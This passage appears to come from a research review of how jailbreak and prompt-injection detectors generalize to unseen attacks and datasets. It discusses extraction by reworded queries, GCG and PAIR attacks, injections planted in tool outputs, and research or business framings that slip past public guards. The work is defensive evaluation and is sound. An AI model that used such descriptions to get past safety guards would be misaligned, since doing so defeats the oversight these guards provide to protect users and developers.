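Example matching predicts this pattern, but the details fit that account less well. Distance only weakly separated wrong verdicts from right ones, with an AUC of 0.593. Code with flaws disclosed later than the training data was furthest away on average, yet the classifier did better on it (57.4%) than on code from unfamiliar projects (51.7%). The classifier was also right 72.2% of the time on one common type of flaw and 54.2% on another, although their average distances were almost the same. Distance may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to detect a flaw in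 unfamiliar code, a difficulty that would also affect a classifier that combines features.

Example matching more specifically predicts that harmless items should cause false alarms when they are closer to unsafe training examples than to safe ones. Ievtushenko and colleagues divided the repaired code into ten groups by this measure. The classifier flagged 9.4% of the group closest to safe examples and 58.8% of the group closest to flawed ones. Again, the relationship was much weaker for individual items. Flawed code made up 51.1% of the ten nearest training examples for false alarms, compared with 46.0% for repaired code that the classifier correctly passed. The researchers measured closeness in the classifier's own embeddings. Training had pushed these apart by label, so closeness would probably be somewhat related to the classifier's verdicts under either account.

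The results on pairs also suggest that the classifier missed the relevant edit. It got both members of a pair right 39.5% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 18.9% to 22.5% on unfamiliar kinds. Independent coin flips would get both right 25% of the time, and a classifier that always gave both members the same verdict would never get both right. The low figures suggest that the classifier often responded to what the two versions had in common, which fits both example matching and a reliance on surface features.

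No published study appears to have plotted the errors of prompt-screening guards against distance from the training data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) comes closest. It trains separate models to predict when a guard's verdict is wrong, then tests them on entire unseen datasets. Models that received labelled examples in their input were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than always trusting the guard. A guard's errors on new data therefore have something in common with its errors elsewhere. This could happen if the guard relies on the same misleading features across datasets, but the study doesn't measure distance, so it can't rule out example matching.

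## Performance when one attack family is held out

Researchers can remove a whole attack family from the training data, rather than only the nearest examples, then train a classifier on the rest and test it on the missing family. Results have ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

Three papers report encouraging results on attacks absent from training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents LoD, a detector that trains on no attacks and reached average AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.98 on six attacks. In *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models protected by a defence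 trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% when the defence was trained on three attack families.

Two results suggest that classifiers generalize poorly to new attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, held out one attack at a time, and their probes' average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70% and often below chance. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards on newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, was 91.0% accurate on public prompts but only 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

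Much of this disagreement comes from how much the training and test data had in common.

| Test | New in the test | Shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGuard | The method of attack | The attacker's goal, the use of many related queries, the pool of safe prompts and the label |
| LoD | Every attack | The main model whose activations it reads |
| AttentionSwitch, plain requests only | Eight of the nine attack types | The benchmarks that supplied the harmful requests, and the main model's existing refusals |
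| Kirch and colleagues | One attack | The harmful requests, and a label that records success instead of harm |
| Young | The requests, their framing and possibly what counts as unsafe | Unknown, because Young didn't control the guards' training data |

### A pattern common to four families

AdvGuard protects system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model before the user's first message. An attacker can try to extract these with a long series of reworded queries, none of which looks suspicious by itself. AdvGuard screens each query with a text classifier, then examines how the queries in a session relate to one another. It computes an embedding of each new query and links the query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold, so reworded versions of the same query form a cluster. A statistical test finds clusters with an unusually high total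 similarity, and a small neural network classifies each of these as an attack or ordinary use. The network receives the strength and pattern of the links, but not the wording of the queries.

This method searches for nearest neighbours among earlier queries from the same session. It isn't example matching, because those queries aren't labelled training examples.

Nayan and colleagues used four extraction methods, based on paraphrasing, optimisation, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and repeated mutation of prompts. They held out each method in turn, trained the network on about 8,000 clusters and tested it on about 2,000, half of which were attacks. The network caught every attack from three of the methods and 99.90% from the fourth when that method was held out, with no false positives.

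The network doesn't receive the queries' wording, so an attack family is new to it only if its queries form a new pattern of links. All four methods produce many related queries, so their clusters probably look alike. The safe prompts in training and test also came from the same pool. A person who repeatedly asks for revisions of an essay would be harder to distinguish from an attacker, since those requests also resemble each other. When the researchers mixed the attacks with multi-turn conversations from three collections, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.10% to 3.40%.

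The complete system, with a detection rate as low as 91.14%, also did worse on some ordinary query streams than the network did on unseen attack families. This is probably because the held-out test gave the network ready-made clusters, so the network's score didn't count attacks that the earlier stages would have missed.

A classifier should succeed on this test under either account. A classifier that combines features could learn the pattern of links that all four methods produce. One that matches examples could compare a cluster from the held-out family with very similar clusters from the other three.

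### Training on no attacks

LoD screens inputs to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It trains a linear classifier for each layer of the main model to separate plain safe inputs from plain harmful ones. For each input, the classifiers produce a list of probabilities, one per layer, that the input is unsafe. An autoencoder then learns to compress and reconstruct the lists that safe inputs produce. LoD flags a new input if the autoencoder reconstructs its list badly, which means the list doesn't look like those of safe inputs.

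Liang and colleagues tested LoD on three main models and six attacks. Four manipulate the prompt or the image, and two add optimised changes to the image.

| Main model | Average AUC | Lowest AUC on any attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 0.925 |
| CogVLM | 0.970 | 0.880 |

The layer scores help explain why this works. On average, the layer classifiers scored attacked inputs as less harmful than plain harmful requests but more harmful than safe inputs. This supports the argument that a probe can detect a harmful request inside an unfamiliar wrapper. Matching on wrappers cannot easily explain the result, because the training data contained no wrappers.

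However, LoD may not have learned to detect harm. Its harmful training inputs came from AdvBench, a collection of requests for dangerous help, and its safe ones came from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures. The two differ in topic and form as well as in harm, so the layer classifiers may partly measure whether an input resembles a question about a picture. The autoencoder learns only what safe inputs look like, so an unusual but harmless input could also have a high reconstruction error. Testing for these problems would require harmless requests in the same attack formats.

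The choice of test data also seems to matter a great deal. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUC of 0.9999 on each of the same three main models, using five of the same six attacks. On the attack that produced CogVLM's lowest score in the other paper, 0.880, it reports an AUC of 1.000. Scores for rival detectors also differ between the two papers. On one attack against LLaVA, JailGuard scored 0.79 in one paper and 0.54 in the other. The two papers therefore probably used different test inputs, and the 0.9999 average may reflect how easy those inputs were to separate more than how well the detector handles new attacks in general.

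The evidence from LoD thus favours feature combination over matching with known attacks, but it doesn't settle whether the features track harm.

### Strengthening refusals that the model already makes

AttentionSwitch is a defence that works inside the main model and doesn't label inputs. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and rescales the outputs of 20% of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. A small learned function sets the scale for each selected head at each token of the prompt. Training selects the heads and fits this function so that the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones as before.

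Obidov and colleagues used 30 training prompts, half of them harmful. They tested five models on 2,115 unseen harmful prompts, 235 for each of nine attack types, counting plain harmful requests as one type. A separate language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 97.22% of a sample. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected | Ordinary harmless prompts answered | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refused |
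|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| GCG only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests alone is the strictest of these tests because the training data contained no GCG-like attacks and no human-written wrappers. In the three-family version, six attack types were missing from training, but five of them search for adversarial text by optimisation, much as GCG does. Only the sixth, PAIR, uses a different method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

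The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the attacks, so the defence added about 25 percentage points. The gain was much larger on some models. DeepSeek-7B rejected 37.87% of PAIR attacks without the defence and 84.68% after training on plain requests.

Fifteen harmful prompts are too few to teach a model what harm is. Their training targets were also based on refusals the undefended model already produced. Most of the ability was therefore probably present before this training, and the 30 prompts strengthened it.

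The result is good evidence that the main models contain something general that connects a wrapped request with a plain one. A defence that matched stored examples could also succeed, but only if its similarity measure mostly ignored the wrapper. The result is evidence against matching on wrappers, but only weak evidence about what a separate classifier learns from thousands of labelled prompts.

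The fixed test set also doesn't cover an adaptive attacker. After training on plain requests alone, the five models rejected an average of 94.7% of the GCG and PAIR prompts in that set, but 85.2% when the researchers ran both methods directly against the defended models.

### Predicting success instead of harm

The probes in Kirch and colleagues' study predict whether an attack succeeds, which is a different task from a safety classifier's. Every prompt in their data contains a harmful request, and an automated grader labelled each attack as a success or failure based on the main model's answer. A probe that recognised harm perfectly would give all these prompts the same label, so it couldn't separate successful attacks from failed ones.

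The researchers took the ten most successful attacks and made ten datasets, each with a different attack held out. They repeated this for five main models and three kinds of probe, one linear and two non-linear. Only a small share of the probes exceeded 80% accuracy on the held-out attack. Probes on the one Mistral model, which the paper describes as not fine-tuned for safety, did consistently better than probes on the other models.

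The same 300 harmful requests appear under every attack, so the probes had already seen the held-out attack's requests in training, an advantage Young's guards probably lacked. This didn't help much, because whether a request succeeds depends on how the attack works on that particular model.

Accuracy below chance needs a further explanation, since a probe that had learned nothing useful should do about as well as guessing on balanced data. Perhaps a feature's meaning changes from one attack to another. Suppose role-play attacks tend to fail when the main model clearly recognises the harmful request. A probe trained on them would learn to treat clear recognition as a sign of failure. But an encoded request can succeed only if the model decodes it, so a clearer representation of that request might be a sign of success. The probe would then predict the wrong outcome for many encoded prompts.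 Kirch and colleagues conclude more generally that different attacks work through different features.

Ball and colleagues found that subtracting one attack's vector from a model's activations also stops other attacks, which seems to conflict with the probe results. But they measured the average effect of adding a jailbreak to a request, while these probes have to distinguish jailbroken prompts that succeed from those that fail. Attacks could share a large average effect that doesn't help predict which prompts will succeed.

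Either account could explain the poor transfer. A probe that combines features fails if a feature's relation to attack success changes in the held-out family, and a probe that matches examples fails if the same request succeeds under one attack but not another. The result suggests that detectors that predict whether an attack will succeed against the main model may not work on new attack families, but it isn't evidence that safety classifiers can't recognise a harmful request presented in a new way.

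### New prompts for public guards

Young's study is closer to what a developer faces when new attacks appear after a guard is installed. The public prompts came from published benchmarks, collections of real jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. For comparison, Young wrote 145 new prompts, of which 135 should be refused and 10 allowed. The two largest groups present harmful requests as research (47 prompts) or as business tasks (28). The other 60 harmful prompts fall into six groups of ten, which include social engineering, direct instructions to override the rules and plain dangerous requests.

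Young puts the margin of error at about 8 percentage points because there were so few new prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop of 57.2 points is far larger than that, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop of 6.5 points is within the margin.

These figures measure accuracy, not detection rate, and the two sets have very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the roughly 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labeled every prompt safe would score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. This 31-point drop would appear to show that the guard does worse on new attacks, although it caught no attacks in either set.

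For Qwen3Guard, this accounts for only a small part of the fall. Even if it passed every harmless public prompt, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful ones to reach 91.0% overall. On the new set it got 49 prompts right, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%. Its detection rate therefore fell by nearly 50 points or more. (The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total, but using the larger number changes this estimate by only about one point.)

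Granite Guardian's loss may be small because it is mediocre on both public and new prompts. Young gives a range of 3% to 50% for detection on the new prompts. If no guard got more than half of them right, Granite Guardian got at most about 57% of the public prompts right. It was also one of two guards that sometimes responded to a prompt with harmful content instead of a verdict.

Young suggests that some guards had the public prompts in their training data, which is plausible because the largest collection of jailbreaks dates from 2022 and 2023. If so, the high public scores partly reflect memorization of those prompts or similar ones, as example matching would predict. But a guard that relies on surface features could also fail on new prompts, because harmful requests framed as research or business may contain few warning words.

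A third possibility is that Young's definition of unsafe differs from the guards'. The 135 prompts include ten borderline policy cases and ten about mental health crises, and a guard's policy might allow some of these. Young's two annotators agreed closely with each other, but they may still have applied a different policy from the guard's developers. However, these two groups can account for at most 20 of the 86 or more harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard missed.

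Young's comparison changes both the requests and their framing, so it can't show which caused the failures. Researchers could separate the two by putting the public requests into the new framings and the new requests into the old templates. If the guards failed only when the framing was new, the framing would be the cause. If they also failed on new requests in the old templates, the cause would lie in the requests or the policy.

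### Simple classifiers as a baseline

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) at IBM compared 15 defences, including four classifiers they trained themselves. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only inputs were the individual words and punctuation marks in a prompt. The other three were fine-tuned versions of the small language models BERT, GPT-2 and DeBERTa.

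The researchers trained all four on one group of datasets, then tested them on unused prompts from that group and on datasets absent from training. The unseen datasets supplied 376 malicious prompts and 10,327 harmless ones. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the familiar datasets first, then for the unseen ones. The false-positive rates were calculated from the precision and detection rates that Zizzo and colleagues report.

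| Classifier | AUC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.990, 0.951 | 61.8%, 39.6% | Both under 0.1% |
| BERT | 0.994, 0.945 | 91.7%, 74.7% | 0.5%, 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994, 0.969 | 85.9%, 75.5% | 0.3%, 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996, 0.976 | 96.3%, 91.0% | 0.4%, 2.9% |

On the unseen datasets, the random forest still had an AUC of 0.951, slightly higher than BERT's. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to rank most malicious prompts above most harmless ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with Liang and colleagues' because the test data differ, but they show that a classifier can reach an AUC above 0.95 on unseen attacks without a feature that tracks harm.

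The random forest would still have been a poor safeguard at its default threshold, because it missed about 60% of the malicious prompts. It flagged almost no harmless ones, so there was room to lower the threshold and catch more attacks. The three language models caught more, but their false-positive rates rose about four- to sevenfold on the unseen datasets. Detection rates alone would not have shown this increase.

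Zizzo and colleagues also tested LangKit's injection detector, which matches examples by design. It measures how similar each prompt's embedding is to the embeddings of known jailbreaks. On the same 10,703 prompts, it had an AUC of 0.954, a detection rate of 65.4% and a false-positive rate of about 1.6%. The random forest had a similar AUC, though it uses a completely different method. But LangKit's developers don't say which jailbreaks the detector stores. If these include well-known prompts that are also in the test, the score partly measures recognition of exact copies.

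Two of the unseen datasets also consist largely of role-play jailbreaks, and the training data already contained some role-play. The test is therefore closer to leave-one-dataset-out testing than to holding out an attack family.

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that small classifiers can compete with guards based on large language models, at a fraction of the cost, if the public datasets represent the variety of jailbreaks well enough. They also conclude that if large guards do generalise better, the public datasets are too narrow to show it. Young's results make the second possibility more credible, since guards that did well on public prompts failed on many of the new ones.

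## Performance when a whole dataset is held out

Zizzo and colleagues tested their classifiers on a few datasets kept out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this with each dataset in a large collection in turn, which is called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Several datasets can contain the same attack family, so LODO mainly tests whether a classifier still works on prompts that other people wrote, collected and labelled.

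Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and published the study at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference, and Zenity may benefit from evidence that existing guards are inadequate. But the code and datasets are public, so other researchers can check the results.

### Seventeen rounds of training

The collection has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. "Malicious" covers plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information such as a password. Most of the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions or emails from the energy company Enron. For the LODO tests, Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless prompts, and six both.

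The main classifiers are linear probes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reads the final layer's activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin first tested it with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the whole collection at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probe is tested on new prompts, but it has trained on others from the same datasets. In LODO, the probe trains on 16 datasets and is tested on the seventeenth.

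| Main model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Fomin reported these gaps. The AUCs given for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8% when a whole dataset is held out.

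The LODO figure pools the scores of 17 probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, pooling can lower the AUC even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well. This probably accounts for some of the gap, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. But ranking within a single dataset was also sometimes poor. Among the six mixed datasets, AUC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of instructions planted in emails, tables and code.

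Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset included in training with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out.

| Dataset | Familiar dataset | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
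| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of prompts, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little.

Results also varied between similar datasets. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Accuracy also depended on the layer used. On BIPIA, it was 63.1% with the final layer and 14.2% with layer 25.

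The most extreme case is InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks that plant instructions in the replies of software tools. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of these attacks, and the probe on Qwen3.5 2B caught none. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on layer 50 caught 28.7%, while a classifier using sparse autoencoder features from the same layer caught all of them.

These results may have little to do with recognising attacks. InjecAgent contains only attacks, all formatted as tool conversations, and none of the harmless collections consists of such conversations. When InjecAgent is held out of training, a probe might place almost everything in this format on one side of its threshold. It would then score near 100% or near 0% whether or not it could detect the injected instruction. Including harmless tool conversations in the test would have shown whether this happened.

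### Features that depend on one dataset

Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label, so any feature that identifies one of them is a shortcut for predicting whether its prompts are malicious. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

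This shows that shortcuts are available, but not that the safety probes use them, since any good representation of text should distinguish a password-extraction attempt from an Enron email. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives more direct evidence from two other probes. It measures how well each probe's scores separate two collections of harmless prompts. A pure harm detector should have an AUC of about 0.5 on this test, but the mid-layer probe had 0.792 and the early-layer probe had 0.866. The early-layer probe had a lower AUC, 0.643, when separating harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark.

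To find which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin uses a retention score. Write w_j for the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on every dataset, and w_j^(−i) for its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention score is the smallest share of the original weight that remains:

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here is an example with three datasets, A, B and C.

| | Weight, all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
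|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| Feature 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |

Feature 1 keeps most of its weight whichever dataset is missing. Feature 2 gets nearly all of its weight from dataset B. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less.

On Llama 3.1 8B, 14 of the 50 sparse features with the largest weights were shortcuts by this definition. Six of the 14 fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple check of firing rates would have passed them. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight without Jayavibhav. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts and one of 0.7 gives 28. On Gemma, a cut-off of 0.5 gives 22 shortcuts among the top 50.

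A feature can have a low retention score without being an accident of data collection. Nearly all the password-extraction attempts come from Mosscap, so without it the classifier would have few examples from which to learn that requests for the password are malicious. A feature that correctly recognised those requests would therefore lose most of its weight. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset Fomin lists.

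Removing the 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only slightly, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information, and so doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The search covered only the top 50 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features, so shortcuts spread across many minor features could still be responsible, though the experiment doesn't show that they are.

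### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in overall LODO accuracy.

| Remedy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 |
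| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these remedies comes close to recovering the accuracy lost on datasets such as Jayavibhav and Mosscap. Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively, so better settings may exist. The remedies also only reweight, remove or transform existing training data, so they can't supply harmless tool conversations if the data have none.

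Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed overall accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. Fomin takes these results as evidence that information about a prompt's source overlaps with information about its safety.

Such an overlap would exist even if the safety probe used only harm. Most of the datasets have a single label, so knowing that a prompt is malicious rules out several sources. A classifier trained to identify the source will therefore use information about harm, and removing its directions will also remove some of that information.

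### Feature combination with the errors of example matching

Fomin's probes add up weighted features, and the study breaks down the score for one correctly classified prompt, a role-play jailbreak that asks about dangerous chemistry. The largest contributions came from features for toxic role-play (15.9), harmful AI responses (13.4) and non-English or encoded text (10.8), although the prompt is in plain English. The feature for chemicals and explosives, which is the closest to the request, added only 3.2.

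A classifier that combines features in this way can still make the same errors as one that recognises familiar sources. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4% when none were. Without them, the remaining emails in the training data came mainly from LLMail, where every prompt is malicious, and BIPIA, where 95% are. Both accounts predict these false alarms. A classifier that adds up features could have learned a positive weight for email formatting, and one that matches examples would match an Enron email to the nearest training prompts, which were malicious emails. Fomin doesn't trace the false alarms to particular features or examples.

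The data also give some evidence against a general feature for injected instructions. In a further test, Fomin left out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% under LODO to 44.6%, so training on either AdvBench or HarmBench had helped the probe with the other. On indirect injections, accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%. If the probe had learned what injections have in common, training on two injection datasets should have helped it with a third, but overall it barely did.

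One comparison in the study looks like a direct contest between the two accounts. Fomin tested a baseline that has no learned weights and classifies each prompt by its Mahalanobis distance from the average malicious prompt and the average harmless one. For a prompt with activations x and an average μ, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where the covariance matrix Σ records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. A difference counts for less in a direction where prompts vary a lot anyway. Under LODO, this baseline was right on 76.0% of prompts and logistic regression on 81.8%, a lead of 5.8 points.

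That comparison does little to settle the question. Like Latent Guard, the baseline uses two averages, so it doesn't represent example matching. If both averages share the same Σ, subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the x² terms and leaves a weighted sum of activations. The comparison would then be between two ways of choosing weights for the same kind of classifier.

The lead also comes entirely from two large datasets, BIPIA and LLMail, where logistic regression was 31 and 37 points more accurate. The baseline did better on nine of the 17 datasets, and without those two it was ahead by about 2.9 points on average, weighted by dataset size. A better test would run a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same activations under LODO and check whether its errors fall on the same prompts as the probe's.

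### Datasets that disagree about what is malicious

As in Young's test, some of the gap may come from different definitions of what counts as malicious.

BIPIA is the clearest candidate. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that many of BIPIA's planted instructions are harmless tasks, such as recommending a book, and argues that a guard may be right to give these a low score. Under a stricter definition, any instruction planted in the user's data is an attack, even if the task is harmless. Fomin doesn't report removing these cases, and BIPIA supplies about one in seven of the collection's prompts. On the mixed datasets, the average gap in accuracy between cross-validation and LODO is 41.1 points with BIPIA and 12.5 without it.

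Biswas also declined to combine BIPIA with LLMail in one test because their attacks have different aims. LLMail's attacks are mostly meant to make an assistant send out private data through its tools, while the BIPIA attacks that Biswas kept are meant to insert harmful content or change how the assistant answers. This difference could help explain why training on one injection dataset helped so little with another.

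Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, describe a related problem where the same prompt appears in several public datasets with conflicting labels. Fomin checked for duplicates across datasets and found only harmless prompts shared between harmless collections, so conflicting labels on identical prompts don't explain the gap. The datasets could still label prompts differently when they are similar but not identical.

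Label differences can't easily explain the whole gap, because false alarms rose sharply even on ordinary Enron emails, which are clearly harmless. Researchers could measure how much the labels contribute by relabeling every dataset under one written policy, repeating the LODO test, and seeing how much the gap shrinks.

### Replications and related tests

No independent group appears to have repeated Fomin's experiment. Goehausen and Sousa ran LODO on 16 public benchmarks, but they used their own company's detector, whose design they don't disclose. They report that it scored far below its average on one dataset, ilion-bench, and attribute this to the dataset's unusual role-play structure. The detector also did poorly on ilion-bench in ordinary cross-validation, with an F1 score of 74.6% compared with 97.4% on the pooled data, so unfamiliarity with the dataset explains at most part of the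 low score.

The closest independent check, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), tested 15 published prompt-injection detectors without retraining them. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a simulation of an AI agent at work. The 15 detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were essentially unrelated.

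PIGuard's published training data explain much of this, since they include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They also include 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on the attack text gave it no advantage in the new setting, which counts against matching on that text alone. PIGuard could still be matching whole inputs, because a short prompt isn't much like a long product record that contains the same sentence.

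Horizon-Labs' detector, whose training data include instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, had the highest detection rates on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, at 82.2% and 100%. Liu searched five of the detector's training sources and found none of the benchmarks' attacks. On BIPIA, the detector caught only 37.7% of attacks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. This is consistent with both combining learned features and matching stored examples.

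Biswas got a similar result with a detector trained on embeddings of direct injections. It flagged nearly every harmless document from an unfamiliar domain, so Biswas concluded that it was detecting domain rather than injection and dropped it from the study.

Two other papers report more encouraging results. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports strong transfer from its own benchmark to another, IHEval. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that the gap between a probe's AUC on its training data and on held-out injection settings shrank as the training set grew. It interprets this as less reliance on shortcuts, but the gap could also have shrunk because more data reduces ordinary overfitting. Fomin's gap remained with roughly 100,000 training prompts, so adding more prompts may not be enough if they come from the same few sources.

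LODO can also miss a shortcut that every dataset shares. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained injection probes on two of AgentDojo's four simulated applications and tested them on the other two. They then built a baseline that uses only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96 on the unseen applications because, in all four applications, injections appear at predictable points in the conversation and usually lengthen the text.

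To remove this cue, Kale and Vishwanath added position-matched harmless versions of the attacked conversations to the training data, along with harmless notices in the attack's formatting and attacks without that formatting. At the default threshold, the median share of injection-free conversations the probe flagged in unseen applications fell from 39% to 6%. But the share of plainly worded attacks it caught also fell, from 89% to 58%.

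## Whether classifiers respond to harm or to wording

Kale and Vishwanath reduced false alarms by training on harmless conversations that resembled attacked ones. Researchers can also use harmless lookalikes to test a finished classifier. A classifier that responds to harm should change its verdict when they remove the harm from a prompt but keep most of its wording, and should give the same verdict when they reword the prompt but keep the harm.

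In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that wrote *SoK*, ran the first kind of test on probes. They began with a simpler test of how well probes work on datasets not used in training.

### Near-zero detection on unseen datasets

The probes read the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained them on safe prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and unsafe prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On prompts from the same datasets not used in training, the probes were right 98.8% to 100% of the time. The table gives their results on three unseen datasets, as ranges over seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

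| Unsafe training data | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% to 20.8% | 10.5% to 30.5% | 12.1% to 43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 4.8% to 11.0% | 0% to 7.5% | 0.4% to 15.2% |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A probe that had learned nothing useful would flag about the same share of both, so something in the training data was probably misleading.

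The probes may have relied on whether a prompt was a question or a command. The unsafe training prompts, from BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions, were mostly questions, while the safe ones, from Alpaca, were mostly commands. A probe could separate the two fairly well by treating questions as unsafe and commands as safe. Such a probe would classify nearly all the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench as safe, because they are also mostly commands. But the probes can't have flagged every question, since Dolly contains many questions and they classified 79% to 95% of its prompts as safe. Wang and colleagues didn't test for this effect. They had two collections of harmless questions, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, but used only Alpaca as safe training data in this experiment.

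Fomin's Llama probe, trained on 16 other datasets, caught most of AdvBench's requests. The near-zero scores are therefore better evidence of how probes perform when trained on only two datasets than of how they perform in general.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from individual words and short phrases. On held-out prompts from the datasets used in training, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate the datasets, as Zizzo and colleagues' random forest also showed, but the probes may not rely on it. The comparison does not favour example matching either, because naive Bayes itself combines features.

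### Keeping the sentence and removing the harm

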